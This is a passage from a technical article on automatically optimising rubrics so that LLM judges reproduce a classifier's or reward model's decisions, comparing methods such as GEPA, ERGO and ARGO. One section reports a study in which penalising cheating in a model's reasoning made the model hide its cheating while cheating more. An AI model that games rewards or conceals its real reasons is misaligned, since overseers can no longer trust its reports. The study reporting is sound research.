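Scoring answers separately is closer to how the reward model works, but the scores are coarse, so answers often tie. When Wang and colleagues had judges score answers from 1 to 9 and took the most likely score, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on human-labelled pairs when it saw both answers together (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), but smaller models often did better scoring them separately. A judge that sees both answers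 should see them in both orders, and the two results should be averaged, because the order affects the verdict.

#### Combining the scores

If a program adds up the scores, each criterion needs a weight. Equal weights count a quality twice when two criteria, such as "clear" and "well organised", nearly always get the same score. Shen and colleagues correct for this by estimating the covariance matrix Σ of the criterion scores, transforming the scores with Σ^(−1/2) to remove the correlations between them, and weighting the transformed scores equally. On the 10,200 human preferences, accuracy was 71.2% with equal weights, 72.6% with weights that a language model chose, and 73.7% with this correction. Their method needs no labels, but someone copying a classifier has plenty and can fit the weights to them, for example by logistic regression.

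The other option is to let the judge weigh the criteria. Early rubrics in Sodhi and colleagues' training run capped the overall score at 3 if an answer invented a citation, and later ones gave percentage weights. The last and most accurate rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the weighing to the judge. Complicated scoring rules are easy to misapply, so dropping them probably helped.

It also removes information that a reader wants. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other is very short and recommends one way. If the rubric rewards all of these qualities without ranking them, it doesn't determine a winner, but a judge will usually pick one anyway. In 29.8% of 400 such conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating what decided the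 choice. Readers learn little about a reward model from a rubric that lists both accuracy and warmth unless it specifies which takes priority. It is worth asking the optimiser model to write priorities in words, such as "a factual error outweighs a friendly tone", and checking whether this lowers agreement.

#### Judge size

The evidence doesn't favour always using the largest judge available. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, Roy and colleagues' best rubric did worse than no rubric. Yet when Zhang and colleagues replaced a judge of 235 billion parameters with one of 32 billion, the chatbot they trained against it was about equally good. Liu and colleagues trained the same small model with the same rubrics and five different judges, and its score on a medical test ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. GPT-4o-mini was the best of the five, and the much more expensive GPT-4o,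 which they tried separately, did no better. A few hundred validation cases and a draft rubric are enough to compare several candidate judges.

Some criteria don't need a language model. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges consistently struggle to check the structure of an answer's format, and that GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time on criteria about ordering. One of Sodhi and colleagues' rubrics includes a preference for refusals under 60 words, and a program can count the words in a refusal and pass the number to the judge.

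### What written reasoning adds

A chain of thought lets the judge apply a rubric in steps instead of giving its verdict straight away. Suppose the rubric flags insults, except where the commenter quotes one to object to it. Given "He called me a moron, and that's not acceptable here", the judge can first find the insult, then work out who said it, then apply the exception.

Pan and colleagues tested this ability on its own by removing the texts. The judge received only a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, or whether they were equal. It had to pick a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to report a conflict if each answer was better on something. Six open-weight models without reasoning got every conflict-free case right but wrongly picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model picked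 the same answer again after the two swapped places, that answer was better on more criteria, although the instructions banned counting. In a follow-up with every possible combination of scores, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 conflicts.

The reasoning also helps the optimiser model revise the rubric. Without it, the optimiser model's input would show only that Perspective flagged "I am a gay man" and the judge didn't. If the judge's reasoning was that the comment contains no insult or threat, the rubric probably needs a new criterion. If it was that the rubric exempts neutral statements about identity, the optimiser model should remove the exemption instead.

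The effect on accuracy is much less consistent. Wang and colleagues tested judges with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The table shows accuracy on 2,985 human-labelled pairs when they used the average of the judge's probability distribution as its verdict.

| Judge and task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer at a time | 87.4% | 88.0% |
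| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer at a time | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, choosing between two | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Small models needed the explanation to compare two answers, but Llama scored single answers better without it. These models date from 2024 and wrote only short explanations, so the results may not apply to current models that reason at length. Later evidence is also mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent without reasoning. On difficult comparisons, the loss was large for weaker models such as Qwen3-30B, but DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better without it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning made judges significantly more accurate, especially on cases that require a lot of reasoning,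 though larger judges had less room to improve.

None of these experiments used a classifier's decisions as labels, and the effect could be reversed when the goal is to copy a classifier. Perspective, for example, may react to a single word, while a judge that reasons carefully about "I am a gay man" has more opportunity to conclude that the comment is harmless, regardless of the rubric. Both settings are worth trying on the validation set before the search begins.

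### Getting a probability from a judge that reasons

Once a judge has written out its reasoning, the probability of its verdict word is usually too close to 1 to match a soft label. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tried reading the probability earlier, by interrupting models 95% of the way through their reasoning and demanding an answer. A correct answer got a higher probability than a wrong one about 52% of the time at the interruption and 58% after the reasoning had finished, compared with 50% by chance, so interrupting didn't help.

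Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by having their judges output only a rating from 1 to 5, with no written reasoning. They then read the probability each judge gives to each digit. If a judge gives 4 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the expected rating is 4.3 and the variance is 0.21. They define the judge's confidence as 1/(1 + variance), here 0.83, and give the more confident judge more weight when combining two judges' ratings. Once they had excluded answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed, using these ratings instead of whole numbers raised the trained model's score from 0.295 to 0.364.

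This takes only one call per judge, but it requires token probabilities. Google's interface didn't provide them for the Gemini model in the study, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped returning them before the project ended.

Repeated sampling works with any judge and keeps the written reasoning, but it is noisy. With k runs, the standard error of the share of runs that choose answer 1 is √(p(1 − p)/k), so for a true probability of 0.80 it is 0.13 with ten runs and 0.04 with a hundred. The noise also inflates the KL divergence. If the classifier's probability and the judge's true probability are both 0.80, ten runs, plus one imaginary run for each answer, give an average divergence of about 0.04 nats, almost half the divergence for a judge whose true probability is 0.60.

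Token probabilities show how close the judge was to writing another verdict at the last step, whereas repeated runs show how often new reasoning leads to another verdict. Repeated runs are therefore more relevant for a judge that reasons. Liu and colleagues didn't try them, so their results don't show which method is better.

A third approach reads the judge's internal activations with a linear probe, a very small trained model. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that probes gave better-calibrated probabilities than repeated generation or asking the judge for its confidence, with about a tenth of the computation. The probe needs access to the judge's internals and some labelled cases. If those labels come from the target classifier, the probe may itself learn part of the classifier's behaviour and store it in weights that nobody can read, which would defeat the purpose of writing a rubric.

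Asking the judge to state a probability takes the least compute. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has the judge write an argument that a criterion is met, then an argument that it isn't, and then a probability, all in one call. Together with a warning about overconfidence, this gave better-calibrated probabilities than a simpler request did. Stated probabilities can still be far off. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the first answer won only 46% of the time in a group of pairs where the judge had put its chance of winning between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.69. A reasonable plan is to rescale the stated probabilities against the classifier's, use them during the search, and save repeated runs for the last few candidate rubrics.

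### Whether the reasoning shows why the judge decided

A chain of thought often cites lines of the rubric, but those lines don't always produce the verdict. Sometimes this is clear from the text itself. In one example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an answer in English because English matched the user's request. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for describing a safeguard without explicitly calling it necessary, which the rubric didn't require. Such errors are fairly harmless because an optimiser model can spot them in the reasoning and propose a clearer line.

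Reasoning that leaves out the real cause is harder to deal with. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that applied a penalty for cheating on tasks to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total amount of cheating also rose by 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating were about as frequent at the end as at the start.

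Searching for a rubric doesn't change the judge's weights, so it can't train the judge to hide its reasons in this way, though the company that built the judge may have done so by accident. A search could still produce a milder version of the problem if it rewarded rubrics that the judge's reasoning cites neatly. The optimiser model might then find wording that makes the judge cite the rubric more often without following it more closely. It is safer to score only the verdicts and use the reasoning for ideas on how to change the rubric.

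Changing a criterion directly tests whether it affects the judge's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of one criterion at a time and left the medical conversation and the answer unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

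The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old, and current models would probably do better. The test may also be too demanding, because reversing a criterion shouldn't always change the verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "recommends against seeing a doctor". But such cases would have to be very common to explain rates this low.

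The same check works on a finished rubric. Suppose one line is an instruction to flag neutral mentions of sexual orientation, and the judge flags 180 of 200 such comments. If deleting the line reduces this to 30, the line was responsible for most of those decisions. If the judge still flags 170, either another line covers these comments or the judge would flag them anyway, and running it without any rubric can help to tell which. The next test is to reverse the line, so that it allows such comments. If the judge still flags them, it is not following the line.

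Two controls are necessary: rerunning the original rubric to see how many verdicts change by chance, and running the edited rubric on unrelated comments to see whether the edit affected other criteria. The results can also test the judge's explanations. If the judge cited the line in all 180 cases but deleting it changes only ten verdicts, the line did not decide most of them.

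## Rewriting the rubric from its mistakes

Once someone has chosen the labels, the measure and the judge, the search for a rubric can begin. Most methods repeat the same loop. For a copy of Perspective, it would go roughly like this:

1. The judge applies the current rubric, say "flag insults and threats", to a batch of comments.
2. A program compares the judge's verdicts with Perspective's and collects the disagreements, such as "I am a gay man".
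3. The optimiser model reads the rubric, the disagreements and usually the judge's reasoning, and writes down why the rubric failed.
4. The optimiser model rewrites the rubric to fix the problem.
5. The judge applies the new rubric to the same batch, to validation cases, or to both.
6. The program keeps the new rubric if agreement has improved and otherwise discards it.

The methods differ mostly in which cases they show the optimiser model and which rubrics they keep in the last step. Their developers tested them on human labels or on questions with known answers, not on the decisions of a trained classifier.

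### Textual gradients

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presented this form of the loop as ProTeGi. In ordinary training, a gradient shows which direction of change in a model's weights would increase its error, and the training program moves the weights the other way. A prompt has no weights to move, so ProTeGi asks a language model for reasons the prompt could have got certain examples wrong, then asks for a new prompt that addresses one of those reasons. Pryzant and colleagues call the written criticism a "gradient".

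At each step, the judge applies a prompt to 64 examples. The optimiser model receives the errors in groups of four, writes four criticisms for each group, and edits the prompt once per criticism. It also paraphrases each edited prompt twice. ProTeGi then tests eight of the new versions, chosen at random, and carries the best four prompts into the next step (beam search).

Testing every version on every example would take too many calls, so ProTeGi tests them a few examples at a time. One of its rules always picks the prompt with the highest value of

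Q + c√(ln t / N)

where Q is the prompt's average score so far, N is the number of examples it has had, t counts the rounds of testing, and c sets how much to favour prompts with few tests. On detecting attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, this gave an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when every prompt got the same number of examples.

Across four tasks with human labels, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. It did 3.9% better than a search that only paraphrased prompts, so the criticism helped a little. Scores peaked after about three steps.

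A new prompt could also fail to address the criticism. One search began with the question "Is the following text hate speech?" The judge had wrongly flagged a bitter comment asking whether a lenient sentence in New Zealand meant that Muslim lives don't matter. The criticism was that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit, and that sarcasm is harder to recognise as harmless. But the question in the new prompt was whether the text targets people for their religion, gender or other characteristics, which doesn't address sarcasm. Pryzant and colleagues think the model relied on its own idea of hate speech instead of the criticism. This is a bigger problem when copying a classifier, because the rubric has to describe the classifier's idea of hate speech.

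In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticism of a prompt works like a gradient. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts using deliberately wrong answers. If it did, the prompts should have become worse at the real task and better at reproducing the wrong answers. But test accuracy didn't fall significantly, and even after 100 steps the prompts failed to reproduce the wrong answers. Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser model mostly improves the format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely learns anything from a particular question.

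To an optimiser model, a classifier's quirks may look much like wrong answers. On two of the three tasks the wrong answers were random, so there was no rule to find. On the third, a set of difficult science questions, the wrong answer was always the option after the right one. A one-sentence rule would have reproduced those labels, but the search didn't find it.

The test was hard because the optimiser model saw only three questions at a time and had no reason to doubt the labels. It would probably do better if it saw more cases and knew that the labels came from a flawed classifier, but Melcer and colleagues didn't try this.

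They also found a prompt that scored well for a bad reason. In a set of logic puzzles, "unknown" was occasionally the right answer, but the judge gave it far too often. The prompt banned that answer altogether, and accuracy rose. A search for Perspective's rubric could similarly raise agreement by adding "when in doubt, do not flag", which doesn't describe what Perspective reacts to. Such lines are easy to spot, and deleting them and measuring agreement again shows how much they contributed.

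### GEPA and its pool of candidates

Most later studies compare their methods with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced. GEPA keeps a growing pool of prompts, any of which may become the parent of the next one. The optimiser model learns from cases in a feedback set, which is separate from the validation set.

In each round, GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set. It records the full trace, including the model's reasoning, its output and any comments from the scoring program. The optimiser model reads the traces, works out which parts of the prompt caused the successes and failures, and writes a new version. GEPA then runs the new version on the same batch. If it beats its parent, GEPA runs it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, GEPA discards it after only a few calls. When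 the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

The scoring program can return any text as feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a human grader's explanation. For a copy of Perspective, the feedback could include Perspective's score for the comment being classified. The program's own score can also penalise some errors more than others. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), which applies GEPA to reviews of research evidence, combines correctness with unequal penalties for errors and a check that the output is valid. It recommends against reporting this combined score as the only measure of performance.

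#### Choosing the parent

GEPA picks a parent from the prompts that do best on at least one case, rather than simply taking the prompt with the best average. Suppose a classifier flags the first two comments below and allows the other two, and the pool contains three rubrics.

| Comment | A: flag insults | B: flag swearing and mentions of sexual orientation | C: flag insults and swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
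| "You're an idiot" (flagged) | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| "I am a gay man" (flagged) | Disagrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| "Damn, what a goal" (allowed) | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| "Thanks for the recipe" (allowed) | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Agreement | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being the next parent in GEPA | 60% | 40% | 0% |

A search that always revises the rubric with the best average score would revise A until one of its descendants overtook it. It would never return to B, although B is the only rubric that gets "I am a gay man" right. GEPA first removes C, because A agrees with the classifier on every comment where C does, and on one more. A and B remain and form the *Pareto front*. GEPA then picks one of them at random to revise, with probability proportional to the number of comments on which it has the best score, counting ties, which is three for A and two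 for B. If the optimiser model revises B by removing swearing from its criteria and adding insults, the new rubric matches all four of the classifier's decisions.

With hard labels and a realistic number of cases, this rule favours good rubrics only slightly. Suppose two rubrics have 85% and 75% agreement on 240 validation comments, and at least one of them is right on each comment. GEPA then picks the better one with probability 204/384, or 53%. It will also rarely remove a rubric, since one lucky verdict on a borderline comment is enough to keep it on the front. Scoring each case by how close the judge's probability is to the classifier's would produce fewer ties and so favour better rubrics more strongly, but it would also make the choice more sensitive to noise in the judge's probabilities.

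Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of choosing the parent on four tasks, keeping the rest of the method the same. The average gain over the starting prompt was 12.4 points with the Pareto front, 6.1 when they always revised the best prompt, and 5.1 with beam search. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run on maths problems in which the front kept a prompt available as a parent despite its lower average. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly because the new prompt specified the expected answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals. Melcer and colleagues describe this kind of gain, and we wouldn't learn much about a classifier from it.

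#### What GEPA achieved

Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an optimiser in the DSPy library, reached 58.7. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, reached 48.9 and needed 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA needed about 3,900 on average. GEPA used most of its runs to score prompts on the validation set.

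The six tasks were two sets of maths problems, answering questions from several documents, checking claims, following detailed instructions, and getting help from an outside model without revealing private information. None involved copying a classifier. An optimiser model can often work out why an answer to one of these tasks is wrong by thinking about the task, but it can't work out by thinking alone why Perspective flagged "I am a gay man".

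Zhou and colleagues point out that GEPA and MIPROv2 also each return a single block of instructions, whereas their method produces a set of separate rules.

### Rules or examples

People can also improve a judge without writing any criteria, by putting labelled examples in its prompt. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2, which searches for both instructions and examples. MIPRO first collects examples that the model handled correctly and has a language model write candidate instructions. It then tries combinations on small batches, while a statistical model estimates which instructions and examples tend to score well. The candidate instructions stay fixed during this search, so a mistake found halfway through can't lead to a new criterion.

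Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that good examples often improved performance the most, but that instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules. Many of a classifier's quirks are conditional rules, such as "flag a mention of sexual orientation even when the comment is friendly".

#### How ERGO learns a rule

*From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares rules with examples and introduces a method called ERGO. ERGO shuffles about 200 labelled cases and goes through them once, in batches of 20. After each batch, the optimiser model has to identify which labels the judge confused and why, write rules that separate them, and rewrite the whole prompt. ERGO scores every version on the validation set and returns the best.

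The optimiser model receives the cases the judge got right as well as its errors. Suppose the judge failed to flag "I am a gay man". From that error alone, the optimiser might propose flagging every comment about the commenter. If the same batch includes "I am a teacher", which the judge correctly allowed, the rule has to be narrower.

One of Cui and colleagues' tasks, TREC, is to sort questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a location, a number, an entity or a human being. Its labels oddly class organisations as human beings. In one run, the third batch contained the question "What Japanese electronics company was named for a coastal city?" The judge chose "entities", but the label was "human beings". The optimiser model attributed the mistake to the judge treating companies as things, and added a rule that questions asking "what company", "what band" or "what team" belong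 under human beings. By Cui and colleagues' count, the rule corrected the judge's answers on more than 25 test questions across all runs.

This is the most encouraging example for anyone copying a classifier. After being shown a single mistake, the optimiser model wrote a readable rule for a convention that nobody could guess from the label's name. But the labels came from people, and a classifier's quirks may be much stranger.

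#### The comparison

Cui and colleagues ran each method five times on eight datasets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. The table shows average accuracy against human labels. The "20 examples" column is for a prompt with 20 varied examples and no optimisation, and the DSPy column uses MIPROv2. The last column is the share of errors that fell in the three most frequently confused pairs of labels when the judge used the 20 examples, which measures how concentrated the errors were.

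| Task | Labels | 20 examples | DSPy | GEPA | ERGO | Errors in top three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 89.3% | 84.6% | 85.3% | 90.0% | 61% |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 22% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 2 | 91.3% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 2 | 85.4% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 88.1% | 100% |
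| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 2 | 93.2% | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 10 | 72.7% | 73.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 17% |
| Discussion topics (20 Newsgroups) | 20 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 68.7% | 66.8% | 17% |
| Voice commands (MASSIVE) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 18% |
| Average | | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 85.6% | |

The averages are practically identical, so optimisation did no better overall than 20 well-chosen examples. Cui and colleagues also cite a study that found prompt optimisation hard to distinguish from a coin flip.

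The results differ more between individual tasks. ERGO did best on TREC, where most errors involved a few pairs of labels and one rule could fix many of them. On CLINC150 the errors were spread over many pairs, but several had the same cause. The judge confused requests to change something, such as setting a reminder, with requests for information about it, and one rule covered this confusion for reminders, calendars and bank accounts.

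Examples did better on 20 Newsgroups, where the topics overlap in many unrelated ways. ERGO's rules for this dataset relied on keywords and often applied to the wrong posts. GEPA gave broader advice, such as that a discussion of "scientific facts" may be part of a religious debate, and this worked somewhat better.

Cui and colleagues then tried six more datasets to check when rules help. ERGO wasn't the best method on any of them, and averaged 78.1% against 78.9% for the 20 examples. On three of the six, the errors were concentrated in a few pairs, as on TREC. They think the label names in two of these already made the distinction obvious, so there was no hidden convention to find. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. Scattered errors seem to be a fairly good sign that rules won't help. Rules may also fail to help when errors are concentrated, so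 that pattern is only a reason to look closer.

The concentration figure is useless for a moderation filter with two labels, because every error involves the same pair of labels. This is why the figure for hate speech is 100%. One has to read the errors to see whether many of them have the same cause.

Examples can't replace a rubric when the goal is to understand a classifier. A judge with 20 of Perspective's decisions in its prompt might match Perspective quite often, but readers would have to guess the rule from the examples. Examples are still a useful baseline, because if the judge matches Perspective much less often with the rubric than with the examples, the rubric probably leaves out something that could be learned.

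ERGO's prompts contain examples as well as rules. When Cui and colleagues let the optimiser model rewrite only the examples, average accuracy was slightly higher (86.2% against 85.6%), but accuracy on TREC was 5.5 points lower. Anyone who uses ERGO to describe a classifier should delete the examples from the finished prompt and measure agreement with the classifier again, because that agreement may depend less on the rules than it seems to.

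#### Using the rubric with a smaller model

A strong model can write the prompt for a cheaper one. Cui and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refine prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku scored 82.9% on the eight datasets with these prompts, compared with 82.4% with prompts it had refined itself and 74.1% with the simple starting prompt.

Almost all of that gain came from two datasets. Haiku improved by 36.7 points on hate speech and 34.7 on TREC, but its average on the other six datasets fell slightly. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts can also transfer in the other direction. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

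For someone copying a classifier, this could reduce the cost of using the finished rubric on many cases, as long as the cheaper judge applies the criteria the same way.

### Keeping repairs from undoing one another

A batch of errors usually contains several unrelated problems. If the optimiser model has to fix them all in one rewrite, it may write something vague like "consider the context carefully". Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026) call this "rule dilution" in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*. Their method, CARO, groups the errors by the correct score and the score the judge gave, and writes a separate repair for each common pair of scores.

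In one task, the judge scored teachers' comments on pupils' maths from 0 to 2. Of its 42 errors, 25 gave a 1 to a comment that deserved 0. One such comment said that a pupil's work "seems to show he has some understanding". The optimiser model attributed these errors to the judge treating such phrases as analysis. It proposed that a remark about partial understanding should score 0 unless the teacher points to something specific in the pupil's work. For a repair like this, CARO also gives the optimiser model the other common errors, such as giving 2 to a comment that deserves 1, so that the model can avoid wording that would make them more frequent.

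On three sets of grading tasks with human scores, CARO reached an average kappa of 0.56. GradeOpt, an earlier method that mixes the errors together, reached 0.47, and the experts' original rubrics reached 0.22. CARO also needed about 8,000 model calls per task instead of 40,000.

CARO also tries a merged version of the repairs in each round, but in 93% of cases the best final rubric came from a repair of a single type of error. That figure overstates the advantage of single repairs, because with four types of error, each round produces four single repairs and one merged one. If all five were equally good, a single repair would be best 80% of the time. The winning rubric may also contain repairs from earlier rounds, so the figure only describes the last edit.

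On one yes-or-no criterion in a physics task, CARO raised accuracy from 15% with the original rubric to 90%. But kappa was −0.02, probably because the judge gave the more common answer nearly every time.

By CARO's definition, a filter with two labels can make only two types of error. It can flag a comment the judge allows, or allow a comment the judge flags. The first type could include both neutral mentions of sexual orientation and sarcastic insults, which need different fixes. It would make sense to divide each type further, for example by having the optimiser model write a short diagnosis of each error and then sorting the diagnoses into groups.

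#### Counting what an edit breaks

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *RUBRICWORLD* by measuring two rates for each edit. The correction rate is the share of previously wrong verdicts that the edit makes right, and the degradation rate is the share of previously right verdicts that it makes wrong.

A low degradation rate can cancel out a much higher correction rate, because most verdicts are usually right to begin with. Suppose a rubric agrees with the classifier on 800 of 1,000 comments. An edit with a correction rate of 30% fixes 60 of the 200 errors, but if its degradation rate is 7.5%, it also breaks 60 of the 800 right verdicts, and agreement stays at 800. A search based only on agreement would discard the edit, though a narrower version of the same rule might keep most of the repairs.

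The effect of an edit also depends on what is already in the rubric. Pu and colleagues made the same edit to two versions of an essay-grading rubric. It corrected 41 scores and spoiled 10 in one version, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 in the other. So an edit that failed early in a search may be worth trying again later.

RubricWorld trains a small model to predict both rates from the proposed edit, the current rubric and the results of earlier edits. In each round, it tests only the most promising of five edits. It accepts that edit only if the edit also does well on cases the search hasn't used.

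With GPT-5 mini as the judge on student essays, RubricWorld raised exact agreement with human scores from 18.2% to 46.7%, while GEPA reached 21.3% and ProTeGi 24.1%. RubricWorld had the best result in 20 of 27 comparisons across datasets, judges and measures, though GradeOpt beat it on short science answers with the same judge. Including the prediction model improved quality but used slightly more tokens over 20 rounds.

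The strict test on fresh cases reduced degradation from 7.8% to 3.2%, with only a small loss in grading quality. The published threshold requires confidence that an edit fixes at least 80% of the errors it targets, but the edits RubricWorld selected fixed 16.2% on average. Few of them seem likely to have passed, so anyone adopting the test should set the threshold from their own early results.

### When a classifier provides the labels

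Human labels contain mistakes that a rubric should not learn. Cui and colleagues found 162 test cases, 4.6% of the total, where ERGO, DSPy and GEPA all gave the same answer in all five runs and the label disagreed. Most of these turned out to be clear labelling errors. When the goal is to copy a classifier, its labels are correct by definition, so a case that every version of the rubric gets wrong is evidence of a criterion the search has missed. Those cases are good ones to read first.

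*J-Miner* (2026) fits rules to a trained classifier's decisions and looks for the smallest set of variables that reproduces those decisions within a chosen margin of error. But it extracts the variables from the classifier's internal states, which outsiders can't access in a service like Perspective.

RubricWorld uses a fresh set of cases in every round. This would use up human labels quickly, but a classifier that answers unlimited queries can label a new set each time. The choice of feedback cases still matters. GEPA draws them at random, while *AdaGEPA* (2026) uses stored results to replace some of the random cases with ones that expose the current prompt's weaknesses. With soft labels, one could pick the cases where the judge's probability is furthest from the classifier's.

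Small batches of records can hide patterns that are obvious in a large collection. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the complete records of an AI agent's work and asked it to write a better prompt. The coding agent wrote programs to count events in the records, then read the relevant ones. It found, for example, that 123 of 284 calls to one tool were exact duplicates. It did all this in a single pass, without testing any prompt, for about $1.60. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.6 points over four tasks, compared with 10.9 for GEPA using the same records. When GEPA and a second optimiser also got separate validation data and could run new trials, the coding agent stayed ahead on only two of the four tasks.

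These were tasks like customer service and editing spreadsheets, not classification, but counting seems well suited to copying a classifier. A coding agent could go through 100,000 of Perspective's scores and find that it flags comments containing the word "gay" far more often than others. A batch of 20 comments might not contain the word at all.

A count like this can't show whether the word "gay" caused the high scores, because many comments that contain it are also insulting. If the labels came from people, the optimiser model would have to put its guess into the rubric and see whether agreement improved. Because a classifier can score new comments, the optimiser can check the guess first. It writes 50 friendly comments that mention a sexual orientation, half of them without the word "gay", and has the classifier score them. The rubric should name the word if only the comments containing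 it score high, and the topic if all of them do.

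## Training a model to write rubrics that match a reward model

In the searches described so far, the optimiser model's weights stay fixed. Its rubrics improve only because each request contains the latest rubric and errors. ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2026, also trains the optimiser model. ARGO is the most direct case of copying a classifier into text, because the labels come from a reward model instead of from people.

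### One round of ARGO

The reward model and the judge stay fixed throughout. Only the optimiser model changes, in rounds of four steps:

1. The optimiser model writes several candidate rubrics. Its instructions allow any criteria relevant to the task, and a typical rubric has a list of criteria, a description of each and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge, a reasoning model, applies each rubric to pairs of answers. A program compares the judge's probabilities with the reward model's, using the KL divergence, and gives each rubric a single score.
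3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the optimiser model's weights, so that it becomes more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. Feedback on these attempts, covering what worked and what didn't, goes into the optimiser model's prompt for the next round.

Sodhi and colleagues don't name their reinforcement learning algorithm. Comparable systems use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each text with the others from the same round. Suppose four rubrics have average divergences of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30 nats, with a mean of 0.25. The update makes the first rubric's wording more likely because its divergence is 0.05 below the mean, and the last rubric's wording less likely because its divergence is 0.05 above.

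This kind of update applies to the whole rubric. If a rubric with one excellent criterion and one useless one scores well, training makes both more likely, and separating them takes comparisons with many other rubrics. GEPA's optimiser model can instead trace a particular error to the line that caused it. ARGO's fourth step reintroduces some written feedback, but that feedback is about whole attempts.

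The optimiser model isn't needed after training, so it doesn't matter that its weights are unreadable. By contrast, the system in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still needs its trained rubric writer, because it writes a new rubric for every question. It also trains the judge, and its labels are preferences between answers rather than a reward model's scores. Average accuracy rose from 58.9% for the untrained model to 74.8%, but some of that gain probably comes from the judge's new weights, and no single text describes what the system rewards.

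#### Criteria that nobody proposes

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the optimiser model already writes sometimes. If no candidate rubric ever mentions the spacing between words, for example, no update can make that criterion more common.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tests Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, using a search that only rewrites text. On questions about politics, the reward model often gave a higher score to an answer with three spaces between words. The search found this by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so a language model proposed "spelling errors" as something the reward model might favour. Later rounds changed this to repeated words, then extra spacing, then triple spaces.

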